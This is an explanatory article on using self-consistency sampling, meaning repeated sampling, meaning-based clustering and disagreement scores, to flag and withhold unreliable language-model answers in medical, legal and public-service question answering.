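# Using self-consistency sampling to detect unreliable answers in high-stakes question answering

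## What self-consistency sampling is and why it might expose a bad answer

Self-consistency sampling checks a language model by asking it the same question several times and comparing the answers. If the answers agree, a system built on the model can show one of them. If they contradict each other, at least one must be wrong, and the system can withhold the answer or pass the question to a person. The check requires no answer key and no access to the model's internals. This suits medicine, law and public information, where developers often use another company's model and see only its text output.

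### How one question gets several answers

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step the model assigns a number, a logit, to every token in its vocabulary, and a function known as the softmax turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one. The software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. The pick is a weighted random draw, as *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) describes it, and a setting called temperature controls how random it is. If token $i$ has logit $z_i$ and the temperature is $T$, the probability of picking that token is

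$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

A low temperature raises the probability of the most likely token, and a high temperature makes the probabilities more even. As $T$ approaches zero, the most likely token's probability approaches one. Greedy decoding means always choosing that token.

*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) gives a medical example. When a model received the question "What is the target of Sotorasib?" repeatedly, with identical instructions, it sometimes answered G12C and sometimes G12D. These are two common mutant forms of the protein KRAS. Sotorasib, a lung cancer drug, targets G12C and does not work against G12D.

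The right answer and the wrong one differ by a single letter. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a model has written "KRAS G12" and now gives C a probability of 0.60 and D a probability of 0.40 at temperature 1. At temperature 0.7 the split becomes 0.64 to 0.36, at 0.5 it is 0.69 to 0.31, and at zero the model writes C every time. If the probabilities were swapped, greedy decoding would produce G12D every time, and the repeatable output would hide how close the two probabilities were. Random draws can reveal this, so the method deliberately leaves some randomness in. A sample is one answer produced this way.

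Setting the temperature to zero does not guarantee that a model will give the same answer twice. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that computers round the results of additions, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digit, and this can change which token the model picks when two are nearly tied. The order often depends on how many other requests the server is handling, because it processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can alter how the hardware groups its additions. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) credits this explanation to Horace He and collaborators at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab. Answers can also change because providers may silently replace a model with a new version under the same name, as *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) points out.

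Rounding matters most when the model's probabilities are split between tokens. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured the effect across several models and types of processor, and found it negligible for tokens with probabilities close to 0 or 1 and significant for those between 0.2 and 0.8, a range that includes both letters in the sotorasib example. These rounding differences are still a poor basis for a check, because a developer cannot control them and they are too small to show how the model's answers are distributed. Developers can reveal that distribution deliberately by sampling at a temperature above zero.

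### From majority vote to warning signal

Repeated sampling first became popular as a way to get better answers. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, prompted models to write out their reasoning before answering, drew 40 samples per question at a temperature of 0.5 or 0.7, and kept the most common final answer, regardless of the reasoning behind it. In one problem, Henry rides 60 miles and stops twice, once after 20 miles and once 15 miles before the end, and the model must find the distance between the stops. With greedy decoding, Google's PaLM-540B left out the last 15 miles and answered 40. Sampled solutions reached the correct answer, 25, through different reasoning. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, choosing the most common answer raised the same model's accuracy from 56.5% to 74.4%.

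Those models are long obsolete, but Wang and colleagues' explanation is still the main reason to expect the method to work. They proposed that different lines of correct reasoning reach the same answer, while mistaken ones tend to reach different answers. This is a hypothesis about how errors behave, and it should fail on some questions. A yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, so all the mistaken samples will agree. A popular misconception can also lead most of the samples to the same wrong answer.

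Weighting each sample's vote by the probability the model gave it did not improve accuracy on GSM8K, where the weighted vote (normalised for length) scored 74.1% and the plain count 74.4%. Wang and colleagues found that the model gave its solutions nearly the same normalised probability, so the probabilities could hardly separate good solutions from bad. The share of samples that matched the majority answer was a better guide and correlated closely with accuracy. Wang and colleagues suggest in passing that low agreement could serve as a sign of low confidence.

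That passing suggestion is the use that matters for high-stakes questions. Wang and colleagues used "self-consistency" to name the voting procedure, but here it means the degree to which samples for the same question agree in meaning. Voting uses this agreement to choose an answer and discards the disagreement, which a warning system keeps as a sign that the answer may be unreliable.

Suppose a system draws five samples for the sotorasib question at temperature 0.7, with invented odds of 0.64 for G12C and 0.36 for G12D. A majority vote would give the right answer about 75% of the time and the wrong one about 25% of the time. The user couldn't tell which had happened, because a three-to-two majority and a unanimous vote would look the same on the screen. A system that shows an answer only when all five samples agree would show the wrong mutation in about 0.6% of cases, but it would show the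 right one in only 11% and decline to answer in the remaining 89%. Declining seems reasonable for this question, since the model has little idea of the answer. On a question where the model strongly favours the right answer, the same rule would reject that answer whenever a single sample differed.

A system can get both an answer and a disagreement score, meaning any number that rises as the samples diverge, from the same samples. In *When Models Hesitate*, Arana, Carandang and colleagues (2026) drew five samples per question from OpenAI and Anthropic models. They used the majority vote as the answer and calculated the entropy of the votes as the disagreement score. The semantic entropy of Farquhar and colleagues applies the same idea to free-text answers. The system then showed the answer if the score was at or below a threshold and otherwise abstained.

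### Instability outside the laboratory

Members of the public also get changing answers from chatbots. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks in 2026. The first report from this benchmark, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, covers 22 questions, from simple factual queries to contested subjects such as voter ID and asylum support. Full Fact's staff annotated the repeated responses by hand against five criteria, including consistency, which the charity defines as giving "materially the same answer to the same question over time" and under different phrasings.

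Full Fact found that the chatbots answered many questions accurately and reliably, and that none repeated the core misinformation around the more sensitive topics. But in a handful of cases the answers were clearly inconsistent, including one in which a model abandoned a coherent answer altogether. Asking a question daily differs somewhat from sampling, because the provider may update the model from one day to the next, or a chatbot with web search may find a new page. A changed answer can then be an improvement rather than random variation.

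Other faults that Full Fact reported would be harder to catch by asking the same question repeatedly, because a chatbot can make them every time without contradicting itself. Chatbots presented outdated information as current, and several gave rules from one part of the United Kingdom as though they applied in all four nations.

The newest models still have this problem. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google researchers, tested 18 models on 544 prompts that most people would find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single attempt, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to succeed consistently over repeated runs and across a family of four closely related prompts. Some of that drop may come from rewording the prompts rather than repeating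 them. The test also used only prompts on which at least one of five models had failed in four tries, so we can infer little from it about how often models answer ordinary questions inconsistently. Still, the results show that a model can score high on single attempts and fail intermittently.

### What makes a setting high-stakes

An unstable answer about film trivia costs nobody much. Three features together make a setting high-stakes in the sense that matters here.

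The most obvious is that errors are expensive. A patient takes the wrong dose, or a tenant misses a deadline for an appeal. BMJ's *Substantial amount of medical information provided by popular chatbots inaccurate and incomplete* (2026) describes a study of five chatbots in which half of the answers to evidence-based medical questions were "somewhat" or "highly" problematic. (How many of those answers would have changed on a second asking is a separate matter.)

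Users often cannot check a chatbot's answer because they are asking about something they do not know, such as which benefit to claim. *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services*, a Computer Weekly article on research by the Open Data Institute (ODI), describes how people tend to follow incorrect advice from automated systems because they "overlook cues signalling errors" or rate the system above their own judgement. Elena Simperl, the ODI's director of research, spoke of "high levels of inconsistency" in current systems when the institute released its benchmark of citizens' questions about public services. Software can detect that inconsistency by asking the same question five times, while a person who asks once sees only one answer.

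Finally, a slower or partial response has to be acceptable. A hospital pharmacist can wait while a system draws five samples, and can accept being told to consult the formulary instead. A paramedic treating a patient in cardiac arrest may not be able to do either, so sampling is a poor fit there, even though errors are just as serious.

### The terms, with a worked example

Farquhar and colleagues use the word *confabulation* for an answer that is both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that it depends on irrelevant details such as the seed of the random number generator. G12D is a confabulation when it turns up in two samples out of five. They distinguish confabulations from answers that are consistently wrong, for instance because the training data contained a common misconception. Such a *repeated error*, also called a self-consistent error in the literature, is a wrong answer that appears in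 all or nearly all samples. For example, if a chatbot always tells a patient in Cardiff that NHS prescriptions carry a charge, which is true in England but not in Wales, its samples will agree no matter how many are drawn.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a hospital asks a model 100 drug questions. The model gets 88 right and 12 wrong. Eight of the wrong answers are confabulations and four are repeated errors. To *withhold* an answer, or abstain, is to not show it to the user. The system withholds 20 answers because their samples disagree too much. Seven of these are confabulations and 13 are correct.

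*Coverage* is the share of questions that the system answers, here 80 out of 100. *Selective risk* is the share of wrong answers among those it shows. Five of the 80 are wrong (the four repeated errors and one confabulation whose samples happened to agree), so the selective risk is 6.25%, against 12% if the system had shown everything. The hospital has roughly halved its error rate, but the system also withheld 13 correct answers. Neither figure means much without the other, because a system that answers one easy question correctly and refuses the other 99 has a selective risk of zero.

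Both figures depend on the hospital's threshold. *AUROC*, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures the quality of the disagreement score without setting a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting as half. An uninformative score has an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect one has an AUROC of 1.

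Suppose two wrong answers have scores of 0.9 and 0, and three right answers have scores of 0, 0 and 0.5. This gives six pairs of one wrong and one right answer. A pair counts as one point if the wrong answer has the higher score and half a point if the scores tie. The wrong answer at 0.9 scores higher than all three right ones, which adds three points. The wrong answer at 0, a repeated error, ties with two right answers and scores lower than the third, which adds one point. The AUROC is therefore 4/6, or 0.67. Without the repeated error, it would be 1. An AUROC measured on one set of questions therefore depends heavily on the kinds of mistake the model makes on those questions.

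### The argument for withholding

In a high-stakes setting, a system does better to withhold inconsistent answers than to show every answer, provided that five premises all hold well enough.

1. **Software can tell a difference in meaning from a difference in wording.** "KRAS G12C" and "the G12C mutant of KRAS" look different and agree. "KRAS G12C" and "KRAS G12D" look almost identical and contradict each other. A program that confuses the two situations will raise alarms over style and miss a wrong drug target.

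2. **A few samples reveal how far the model's answers spread.** With odds of 0.64 to 0.36, five samples will show some disagreement 89% of the time. If the model gives the wrong answer only one time in 20, all five samples will be right, and the spread invisible, about 77% of the time.

3. **Spread goes with error.** Disagreement has to be more common around wrong answers than around right ones. Repeated errors count against this premise, and so do questions on which the samples wander although the answer that the system would have shown is correct.

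4. **A threshold chosen on past questions holds for new ones.** A developer sets the threshold with a calibration set, a collection of questions with known answers. The selective risk measured there is a promise about the future only if the future resembles it. Harder questions could break the promise, and so could a silent update to the model.

5. **What replaces the withheld answer is better than the answer.** The replacement, or fallback, may be a search of trusted documents, a stronger model, a human reviewer or a plain refusal. This premise has little to do with language models. A patient who gets a refusal may ring a pharmacist, or may go and ask a worse chatbot, and the 13 good answers that the hospital withheld were worth something to the people who asked.

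## When two sampled answers contradict each other

A warning system has to determine which samples agree before it can measure disagreement. The first premise of the argument for withholding is that software can do this. This is difficult partly because of the software and partly because agreement depends on the question. The same two answers can agree in reply to one question and conflict in reply to another.

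### Agreement depends on the question

One statement entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. "Sotorasib targets KRAS G12C" entails "Sotorasib targets a form of KRAS", but the reverse does not hold, since the form might be G12D. Two answers are equivalent if each entails the other, and they contradict each other if they cannot both be true. Many pairs are neither equivalent nor contradictory. If one answer names the drug's target and the other names the cancer it treats, researchers label the pair neutral.

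Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, point out that "Paris" entails nothing by itself, because it is not a statement. As an answer to "What is the capital of France?" it entails "The capital of France is Paris." The question also determines how much detail an answer needs. If a student asks which protein sotorasib acts on, "KRAS" and "KRAS G12C" agree. If a doctor asks which mutation a patient must have to receive the drug, "KRAS" does not answer the question.

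### Four ways to compare two answers

Exact match treats two answers as the same if their text is identical after some tidying. It suits multiple-choice letters, and it suits numbers if the software first converts the units, so that "0.5 g" equals "500 mg". It can also work for names. *Selectively Answering Ambiguous Questions* (Cole, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compared short answers after lowercasing them and removing punctuation, and found that a trained equivalence model brought no meaningful improvement. But exact match would count "KRAS G12C" and "the G12C mutant of KRAS" as a disagreement, so free-text answers need to be compared by meaning.

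Software can check whether two answers agree by comparing their embeddings, which takes little compute. An embedding model turns a text into a long list of numbers, and texts about similar things get similar lists. The software compares two lists by their cosine similarity, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. But contradictory answers are usually about the same thing, so they can also score highly. In *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026) took correct answers, changed only the key fact in each, and measured an average similarity of 0.91 between the two versions. A check that rates contradictions this highly would be dangerous when answers differ only by one letter in a drug's name.

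An entailment model is a fairly small language model trained on sentence pairs labelled by people. Given two texts, it outputs entailment, neutral or contradiction. Kuhn and colleagues checked theirs by hand on 300 answers from each of two question sets. It correctly judged whether answers meant the same thing 93% of the time on trivia and 95% on questions about a supplied passage.

Entailment models tend to make the opposite mistake from embeddings, separating answers that agree. When Hoche and colleagues paired correct answers of very different lengths, such as "It is Paris." and a longer sentence, the entailment models they tested gave an average similarity of only 0.29. *Improving Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models via Semantic Embeddings* (2024) has a similar example, in which two accurate descriptions of heating ice fail the entailment test because they present the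 information in a different order. To fix this, that paper returned to cosine similarity, which would replace these false alarms with missed contradictions.

Hoche and colleagues chose pairs that differ greatly in length, and 0.29 is an average score on those pairs, not an error rate on ordinary ones. It therefore does not refute the 93%, but it does suggest that a system should ask for answers of uniform length before comparing them.

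The remaining option is to ask a general-purpose language model. Farquhar and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 the question and two possible answers, asked whether the first answer entails the second, and allowed only the replies "entailment", "contradiction" or "neutral". They chose this method for their sentence-length answers because its results agreed well with human raters.

McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025) compared the methods in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*. A human annotator sorted 100 answers to each of 131 short questions by meaning. Where the answers to a question differed in meaning, a GPT-4o-mini judge matched the annotator on 84% of pairs and an entailment model on 85%. Embeddings reached 82% with a well-chosen cut-off, but only 66% with the loosest one tried. So on short factual answers, a small entailment model did as well as a much larger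 judge, and embeddings can do nearly as well if a developer has labelled examples for tuning the cut-off.

With a judge, the developer can specify which differences between answers count. The judge prompt in *Do I Really Know?* (2026) limits the comparison to the person, place or other entity that answers the question, and excludes explanations and tone. A hospital could instead instruct the judge to treat any difference in dose as a contradiction.

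Having a judge compare every pair of answers also takes a lot of compute, since ten samples make 45 pairs. *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention* (Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues, 2024) describes two ways to reduce this. The judge can compare one answer with all the others in a single prompt, or the system can generate one answer by greedy decoding and compare the samples only with that answer.

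Changing only how answers are compared can make disagreement scores much better at detecting wrong answers. Hoche and colleagues trained a small model solely to compare answers. They sampled answers from Llama 3.1 8B, had another model mark them right or wrong, and trained the small model to place two right answers close together and a right and a wrong one far apart. They then used it in seven existing disagreement scores without changing the formulas. This helped in 120 of 126 comparisons and raised the average AUROC of semantic entropy from 0.61 to 0.73. It also cut the time to compare 20 samples from over a second to a few hundredths of a second.

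This evidence is limited because the answering models had at most about 8 billion parameters and the main results do not include a language model as judge. The training also assumes that all correct answers to a question mean the same thing, which is false for some questions.

### Sorting samples into clusters

Pairwise verdicts still have to become groups. The usual procedure is bidirectional entailment clustering, which Kuhn and colleagues introduced for sampled answers and Farquhar and colleagues kept:

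1. Put the first sample in a cluster of its own.
2. Take the next sample and compare it with the first member of an existing cluster. Attach the question to both answers, and check for entailment in each direction.
3. If both checks find entailment, add the sample to that cluster. If not, try the next cluster.
4. If the sample matches no cluster, start a new one with it.
5. Repeat from step 2 until every sample has a cluster.

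Five invented samples for the sotorasib question illustrate the clustering. They are, in order, "KRAS G12C", "Sotorasib targets the G12C mutant of KRAS", "KRAS G12D", "The KRAS protein" and "KRAS G12C". The second sample joins the first. The third contradicts them and starts a new cluster. The fourth follows from both "KRAS G12C" and "KRAS G12D" but entails neither, so it fails the two-way check against each cluster and gets its own. The fifth joins the first two. Semantic entropy turns the cluster sizes of three, one and one into a single number.

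The procedure compared only five of the ten possible pairs here because it checks just one member of each cluster. This shortcut relies on equivalence being transitive: if A means the same as B, and B means the same as C, then A means the same as C.

The rule is so strict that the "KRAS protein" sample counts as disagreement even though it contradicts nothing. Farquhar and colleagues report a false alarm of this kind from their own tests. A model correctly answered that the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service on 1 October 1998. Two of the samples gave the same date, and one gave only the year. The clustering separated the year from the full date, so the system flagged the correct answer as a likely confabulation.

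A looser rule, which Farquhar and colleagues used for longer texts, would avoid this by counting two answers as the same if at least one entails the other and neither contradicts the other. "1998" and "1 October 1998" then fall into one cluster. However, the looser rule is not transitive, so the result can depend on the order in which the software reads the samples. Suppose another sample is "15 November 1998". "1998" is compatible with both dates, but the dates contradict each other. If the software reads "1998" first, both dates match it and all the samples fall into one cluster, which shows no disagreement. If it reads "1 October 1998" first, "1998" joins that cluster and "15 November 1998" ends up alone, which produces a warning.

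Under the strict rule, equivalence is logically transitive, but not always in practice, because entailment models make mistakes, including accepting pairs that are not quite equivalent. Kuhn and colleagues acknowledge that their clusters might therefore depend on the order in which answers are compared, but they inspected the outputs and found no noticeable problem. This is reassuring for short trivia answers, but less so for answers with many ranges and qualifications, where near-equivalence is common.

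Comparing every pair of answers removes the dependence on order. *HEDGE* (2025), a method for questions about images, links all mutually entailing answers and merges each chain of linked answers into one cluster, with a filter to keep contradictions apart. Without such a filter, chain merging under the looser rule would put 1 October and 15 November together because both link to "1998". *A statistically consistent measure of semantic uncertainty using Language Models* (2025) uses spectral clustering, which finds groups with many links inside them and few between them, so one mistaken verdict is less likely to merge two groups. A developer who keeps the order-dependent procedure to save computation can shuffle the samples, run it again and see whether the clusters change.

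No clustering method is reliable when the samples make no sense. When Kuhn and colleagues raised the temperature to 1.5, many answers became nonsensical combinations of words from the supplied passage, and the accuracy of their equivalence check fell to 61%.

### Doses, warnings and reasons

The looser rule can wrongly merge different doses, although the BSkyB case might suggest that it is the better rule. For example, one sample might give a starting dose of 5 mg and another 5 to 10 mg. Since 5 mg lies within the range, an entailment model could decide that the first answer entails the second, and the looser rule would then merge them. The strict rule keeps them separate, which matters because a nurse following the second answer could give 10 mg, twice the dose in the first.

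One useful test is whether someone could follow one answer and do something the other rules out. By that test, a year and a full date agree in a trivia quiz but conflict when a solicitor needs to know the day a time limit expires. For doses, software can extract the lower limit, upper limit, unit and frequency from each sample and require all four to match, rather than rely on a language model's similarity judgment.

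Omissions are harder to judge. Suppose someone asks whether they can take ibuprofen for back pain, and one sample says yes while another says yes, but not with a stomach ulcer. The strict rule separates these answers because the first does not entail the warning, whereas the looser rule may hide the omission. But the strict rule reacts to any added content, so it would also separate the answers if the second added only that pharmacies sell ibuprofen without a prescription. Distinguishing a missing contraindication from missing trivia requires either a judge with instructions about which content matters or a comparison of individual claims.

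Two samples can also reach the same conclusion for opposite reasons. Suppose both say a patient should not take a drug, one because the patient's blood pressure is too high and the other because it is too low. A majority vote, or a judge that compares only conclusions, will count the two as agreeing. Yet at least one sample is wrong about the patient's blood pressure, and a doctor who acted on its reason might treat the wrong problem.

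Pesaranghader and Li (2026), in *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models*, give an example from banking. A model correctly rejects a mortgage application but cites a ratio above 0.7, when the guideline's limit is 0.6. They recommend RACE, a method that measures how much both the reasoning and the answers vary between samples. If every sample cited 0.7, there would be no variation to measure. Reasons can also vary without being wrong. For example, a patient may have two good reasons to avoid a drug, and each sample may mention one. A sensible rule would require the samples to reach equivalent conclusions, but would only require that their reasons not contradict each other.

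The first premise therefore holds fairly well when an answer is a single name, number or option. For advice with ranges, conditions and reasons, it holds only if the developer has decided which differences matter and tested the comparison method on examples from the same field. A high agreement rate on trivia is weak evidence that the method will detect a missing warning.

### Comparing long answers

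Whole paragraphs seldom entail each other, even when every fact in them is consistent. *SelfCheckGPT* (2023), by Potsawee Manakul, Adian Liusie and Mark Gales, dealt with this by checking one sentence at a time. The system generates an answer and then several more samples from the same prompt. It scores each sentence of the answer by how much the other samples contradict it on average. A sentence stating someone's birthplace, for example, scores high if the other samples contradict it and low if they confirm it.

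Manakul and colleagues tested this method on 238 passages written by GPT-3, nearly all of them about people. The version that used a language model to make the comparisons worked best, but it required a lot of computation. They also acknowledged that a sentence may contain both true and false information, in which case no single score accurately describes the whole sentence.

Later methods split sentences into claims. Farquhar and colleagues' version also turns each claim into questions, because a resampled biography may discuss the person's family where the first discussed their career. A language model lists the factual claims in the text and, for each one, writes six questions that the claim could answer. The original model answers each question three times, in as few words as possible. The system scores how much those three answers and the original claim disagree, then averages the scores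 over the six questions. If more than half of the answers to a question contain a phrase such as "unknown" or "not available", the system treats the uncertainty as maximal.

The test covered 21 biographies by GPT-4 containing 150 claims, of which 45 were false. Each claim required 18 new answers, or nearly 130 per biography. The main source of error was poorly aimed questions. *IUQ* (2026), which also asks several questions per claim, illustrates why one question may not be enough. A model may extract as a single claim that someone was born in 1976 in Osaka, which contains both a date and a place.

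More recent evidence suggests that the questions are often unnecessary. Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, a study from the American health company CVS Health, compared several families of methods across models and sets of questions. Scoring claims generally worked better than scoring sentences. The simplest way of scoring a claim, which checks it directly against the full text of the other samples, did as well as or better than the more complex ones. If $s$ is a claim and $y_1, \dots, y_m$ are the other samples, its confidence is

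$$c(s) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\eta(y_j, s)$$

where $\eta(y_j, s)$ is a number from 0 to 1 for how well sample $y_j$ supports the claim. This is close to SelfCheckGPT's procedure with claims in place of sentences, and it is a reasonable default for a new system.

The developer still has to decide how to score samples that do not mention a claim. Suppose an answer includes the claim that a drug can damage the kidneys. Of five other samples, two confirm it, one denies it and two do not mention it, and the model assigns each of these verdicts a probability of 1. If $\eta$ is the probability that a sample entails the claim, the claim's confidence is 2/5, or 0.4. If $\eta$ is the probability that a sample does not contradict the claim, the confidence is 4/5, or 0.8. The entailment version gives lower confidence to claims that other samples omit, so it will flag some invented claims and also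 some obscure facts.

Neither version can detect an omission, such as a missing ulcer warning in the answer on ibuprofen, because both start from the claims in the displayed answer. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a graph-based method that collects the distinct claims from all the samples and links each claim to the samples that support it. The method is meant for scoring claims, and Bouchard and colleagues found no general advantage in using it that way. But a medical system could use the same list to look for warnings that appear in some samples and are missing from the displayed answer.

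### Disagreement without a mistake

Samples can also differ when none of them is wrong, for example when a question has several right answers. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) includes a request to name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War, and a model that knows both may name either. McCabe and colleagues' test set includes a request for a piece by Beethoven, which has several hundred right answers. Even a model that knows all of them could produce ten clusters from ten samples.

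Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues propose redefining a match as two answers that are equally correct. London and Paris would then match as answers to a request for a European capital. This works if the judge knows the subject. If one sampled answer is Paris and another is Geneva, the judge has to know that Geneva is not a capital, which means it is checking facts and not just consistency.

Changing the question may be easier. McCabe and colleagues observe that "Name a continent on Earth" has seven possible answers, while "Name all the continents on Earth" has one. A system could ask for the complete list in each sample and compare the lists item by item. The full list may also be more useful to a patient who asks for an alternative to a drug.

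Sampled answers can also contradict each other because the question is ambiguous. Cole and colleagues distinguish denotational uncertainty, which is about what a question means, from epistemic uncertainty, which is about the answer once the meaning is clear. The answer to "Where does the new Fallout game take place?" depends on which game the person has in mind. Less obviously, the answer to "Who won more games between the Packers and the Bears?" depends on when someone asks. They cite an earlier finding that over half of the questions in NQ-Open, a widely used set drawn from Google searches, are underspecified.

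The experiment used Google's PaLM, now obsolete, with ten samples per question. For ambiguous questions, the prompt told the model to state an interpretation before answering. The disagreement score was based on how many samples matched the greedy answer. On unambiguous questions, the score had an AUROC of 0.83, slightly below the 0.84 of the model's own probabilities. On ambiguous questions, the score's AUROC was 0.82, while that of the probabilities fell to 0.73. Even so, the share of questions that the system could answer while keeping 80% accuracy dropped from 45% for unambiguous questions to 26% for ambiguous ones.

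These results should be interpreted with care because Cole and colleagues counted an answer as correct if it fitted any interpretation of the question. By that standard, telling a patient in Cardiff that NHS prescriptions carry a charge would be correct, because they do in England. They also tried a stricter standard, which gave an AUROC of 0.81. It compared the answer with the interpretation the model had stated, which may not be what the user meant.

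*Why Don't You Know?* tested the effect of ambiguity more directly. It used 539 sets of three related questions: one with a single right answer, one with several, and one so vague that the only acceptable response is to ask for clarification. The study ran 16 uncertainty measures on five models, including GPT-4.1, and scored how well each measure picked out wrong answers, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Semantic entropy scored 0.59 on questions with one right answer, 0.43 on those with several, and 0.44 on a mix of clear and vague questions.

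These two declines happened for opposite reasons. Having several right answers raised the uncertainty scores, which produces false alarms, while ambiguity lowered them. The model probably settles on one reading of an ambiguous question and answers it every time, so the samples agree with each other but possibly not with what the user meant. Ambiguity can therefore cause missed warnings as well as false ones, and a low disagreement score does not show that the question was clear.

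Samples can also contradict each other because the law or medical evidence is unsettled. If two courts have read the same clause in opposite ways, one sample may report the first ruling and another the second. Each sample would describe a ruling accurately but give a misleading picture of the law. The system should then withhold a one-sided answer, even though the model may know the subject well. To test for this, the system can ask the model to set out the competing positions and sample again. If the new samples describe the same disagreement, the system can report that the question is open. If they describe different disagreements, the model is probably guessing.

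### When to ask the user

The model should ask a clarifying question when the user knows something that would change the answer. *Why Don't You Know?* similarly recommends asking the user when a question is ambiguous, and abstaining or searching outside sources when the model lacks knowledge. These cases are hard to tell apart. Cole and colleagues' best method identified ambiguous questions with 58% accuracy on a set where 53% were ambiguous, so labeling every question ambiguous would have been almost as accurate.

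Later work improved on this by looking at how often each answer recurs. Shi, Castellucci and colleagues (2025), in *Ambiguity Detection and Uncertainty Calibration for Question Answering with Large Language Models*, repeatedly prompted models to list every plausible answer to a question about a supplied text. The question probably has several readings if the same few answers recur, whereas the model probably does not know the answer if many different ones appear once or twice each. A small classifier trained on these frequencies identified ambiguous questions with up to 71% accuracy, compared with 47% when the same model was asked directly whether a question was ambiguous. The models were from the Llama 2 generation and newer ones may do better, but 71% is too low to rely on alone.

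Another approach is to fill in the missing detail and see whether the disagreement disappears. *Mind the Ambiguity* (2026), which concerns medical questions, describes methods that generate several clarified versions of a question and measure how the answers vary. Suppose a patient asks whether NHS prescriptions are free, and the samples split between yes and no. The system adds "in England" to one version and "in Wales" to another, then samples each. If the answers agree within each version but differ between them, the patient's location explains the split, and the system should ask for it. For the sotorasib question, no fact about the user could settle whether the drug targets G12C or G12D, so asking would waste the user's time.

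*Mind the Ambiguity* argues that this extra sampling is too slow for medical questions in real time. Where the missing facts are predictable, it is faster for a service to ask for them before drawing any samples. For example, benefits rules differ between nations, and pregnancy, age and other drugs can change advice about medicines. Asking first also covers cases in which the model would have assumed the same wrong reading every time.

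## How disagreement is turned into a score

Suppose ten samples for the sotorasib question fall into three meaning clusters. Seven give G12C, two give G12D and one gives G13D, another KRAS mutation. To compare this result with a threshold, a system has to reduce the cluster sizes 7, 2 and 1 to a single number. Several formulas do this, and they can rank the same two questions in opposite orders.

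### Scores from cluster sizes

Let $n$ be the number of samples and $n_1, n_2, \dots$ the cluster sizes, largest first. The share of samples in cluster $k$ is $p_k = n_k/n$, so the shares here are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1.

The simplest score is the majority share, $p_1$, which is 0.7. *Selectively Answering Visual Questions* (2024) uses it to decide whether a model should answer a question about an image, and traces it to the variation ratio, a statistical measure from 1973. Another score, the gap, is the majority share minus the second-largest cluster's share, $p_1 - p_2$, which is 0.5. Both scores rise with agreement, so subtracting either from one gives a disagreement score.

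The pairwise disagreement rate is the share of all pairs of samples whose members fall in different clusters:

$$1 - \frac{\sum_k n_k(n_k-1)}{n(n-1)}$$

Ten samples make 45 pairs. The cluster of seven contains 21 agreeing pairs and the cluster of two contains one, so the other 23 pairs disagree and the disagreement rate is 23/45, or 0.51. Cherif (2026), in *HalluScan*, adapts this to longer answers by splitting each sample into claims. The agreement between two samples is then the number of claims found in both divided by the number found in either.

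Entropy uses every cluster:

$$H = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$$

The three clusters contribute 0.25, 0.32 and 0.23, for a total entropy of 0.80 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms (1.16 bits in base 2). Entropy is zero when all the samples agree and reaches its maximum, $\ln n$, when no two agree. That maximum is 2.30 for ten samples but 1.61 for five, so a threshold chosen for ten samples will not suit five. Cherif divides the entropy by $\ln n$ to keep it between 0 and 1, which gives 0.35 here.

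Now suppose that one of the two G12D samples had named yet another mutation. The clusters would be 7, 1, 1 and 1.

| Score | 7, 2, 1 | 7, 1, 1, 1 | Which split looks riskier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority share | 0.70 | 0.70 | Neither |
| Gap | 0.50 | 0.60 | 7, 2, 1 |
| Pairwise disagreement | 0.51 | 0.53 | 7, 1, 1, 1 |
| Entropy (nats) | 0.80 | 0.94 | 7, 1, 1, 1 |

All of these calculations first need a rule for samples that contain no answer. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) counts them as a separate option, which is safer than discarding them. If six samples decline to answer and four say G12C, discarding the six leaves four samples in perfect agreement, while counting them gives an entropy of 0.67 nats.

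### Why the gap and entropy disagree

The gap depends only on the sizes of the two largest clusters. When the second G12D sample switches to a new answer, the runner-up shrinks and the gap widens, so the majority answer looks safer. Entropy rises, because it also reflects how many different answers there are, and the switch adds one.

*Calibrating Large Language Models with Sample Consistency* (Lyu, Shridhar and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with two more extreme cases, each with ten possible answers. The top answer has 50% of the samples in both, so the majority share is the same. In the first case, the runner-up has 49% and the other eight answers split the remaining 1%. In the second, the other nine answers share the remaining 50% equally. The gap between the top two answers is 0.01 in the first case and 0.44 in the second, so by that measure the first is far less reliable.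 Entropy is 0.76 nats in the first case and 1.79 in the second, so it ranks the second as less reliable.

When a question has a few definite candidate answers, such as two possible doses, the gap suits a system that shows the majority answer, because the main danger is that the runner-up is right. The gap also fits Wang and colleagues' hypothesis that wrong answers tend to differ from one another. Three dissenting samples that each give a different answer look like stray errors, but two that agree with each other might be right.

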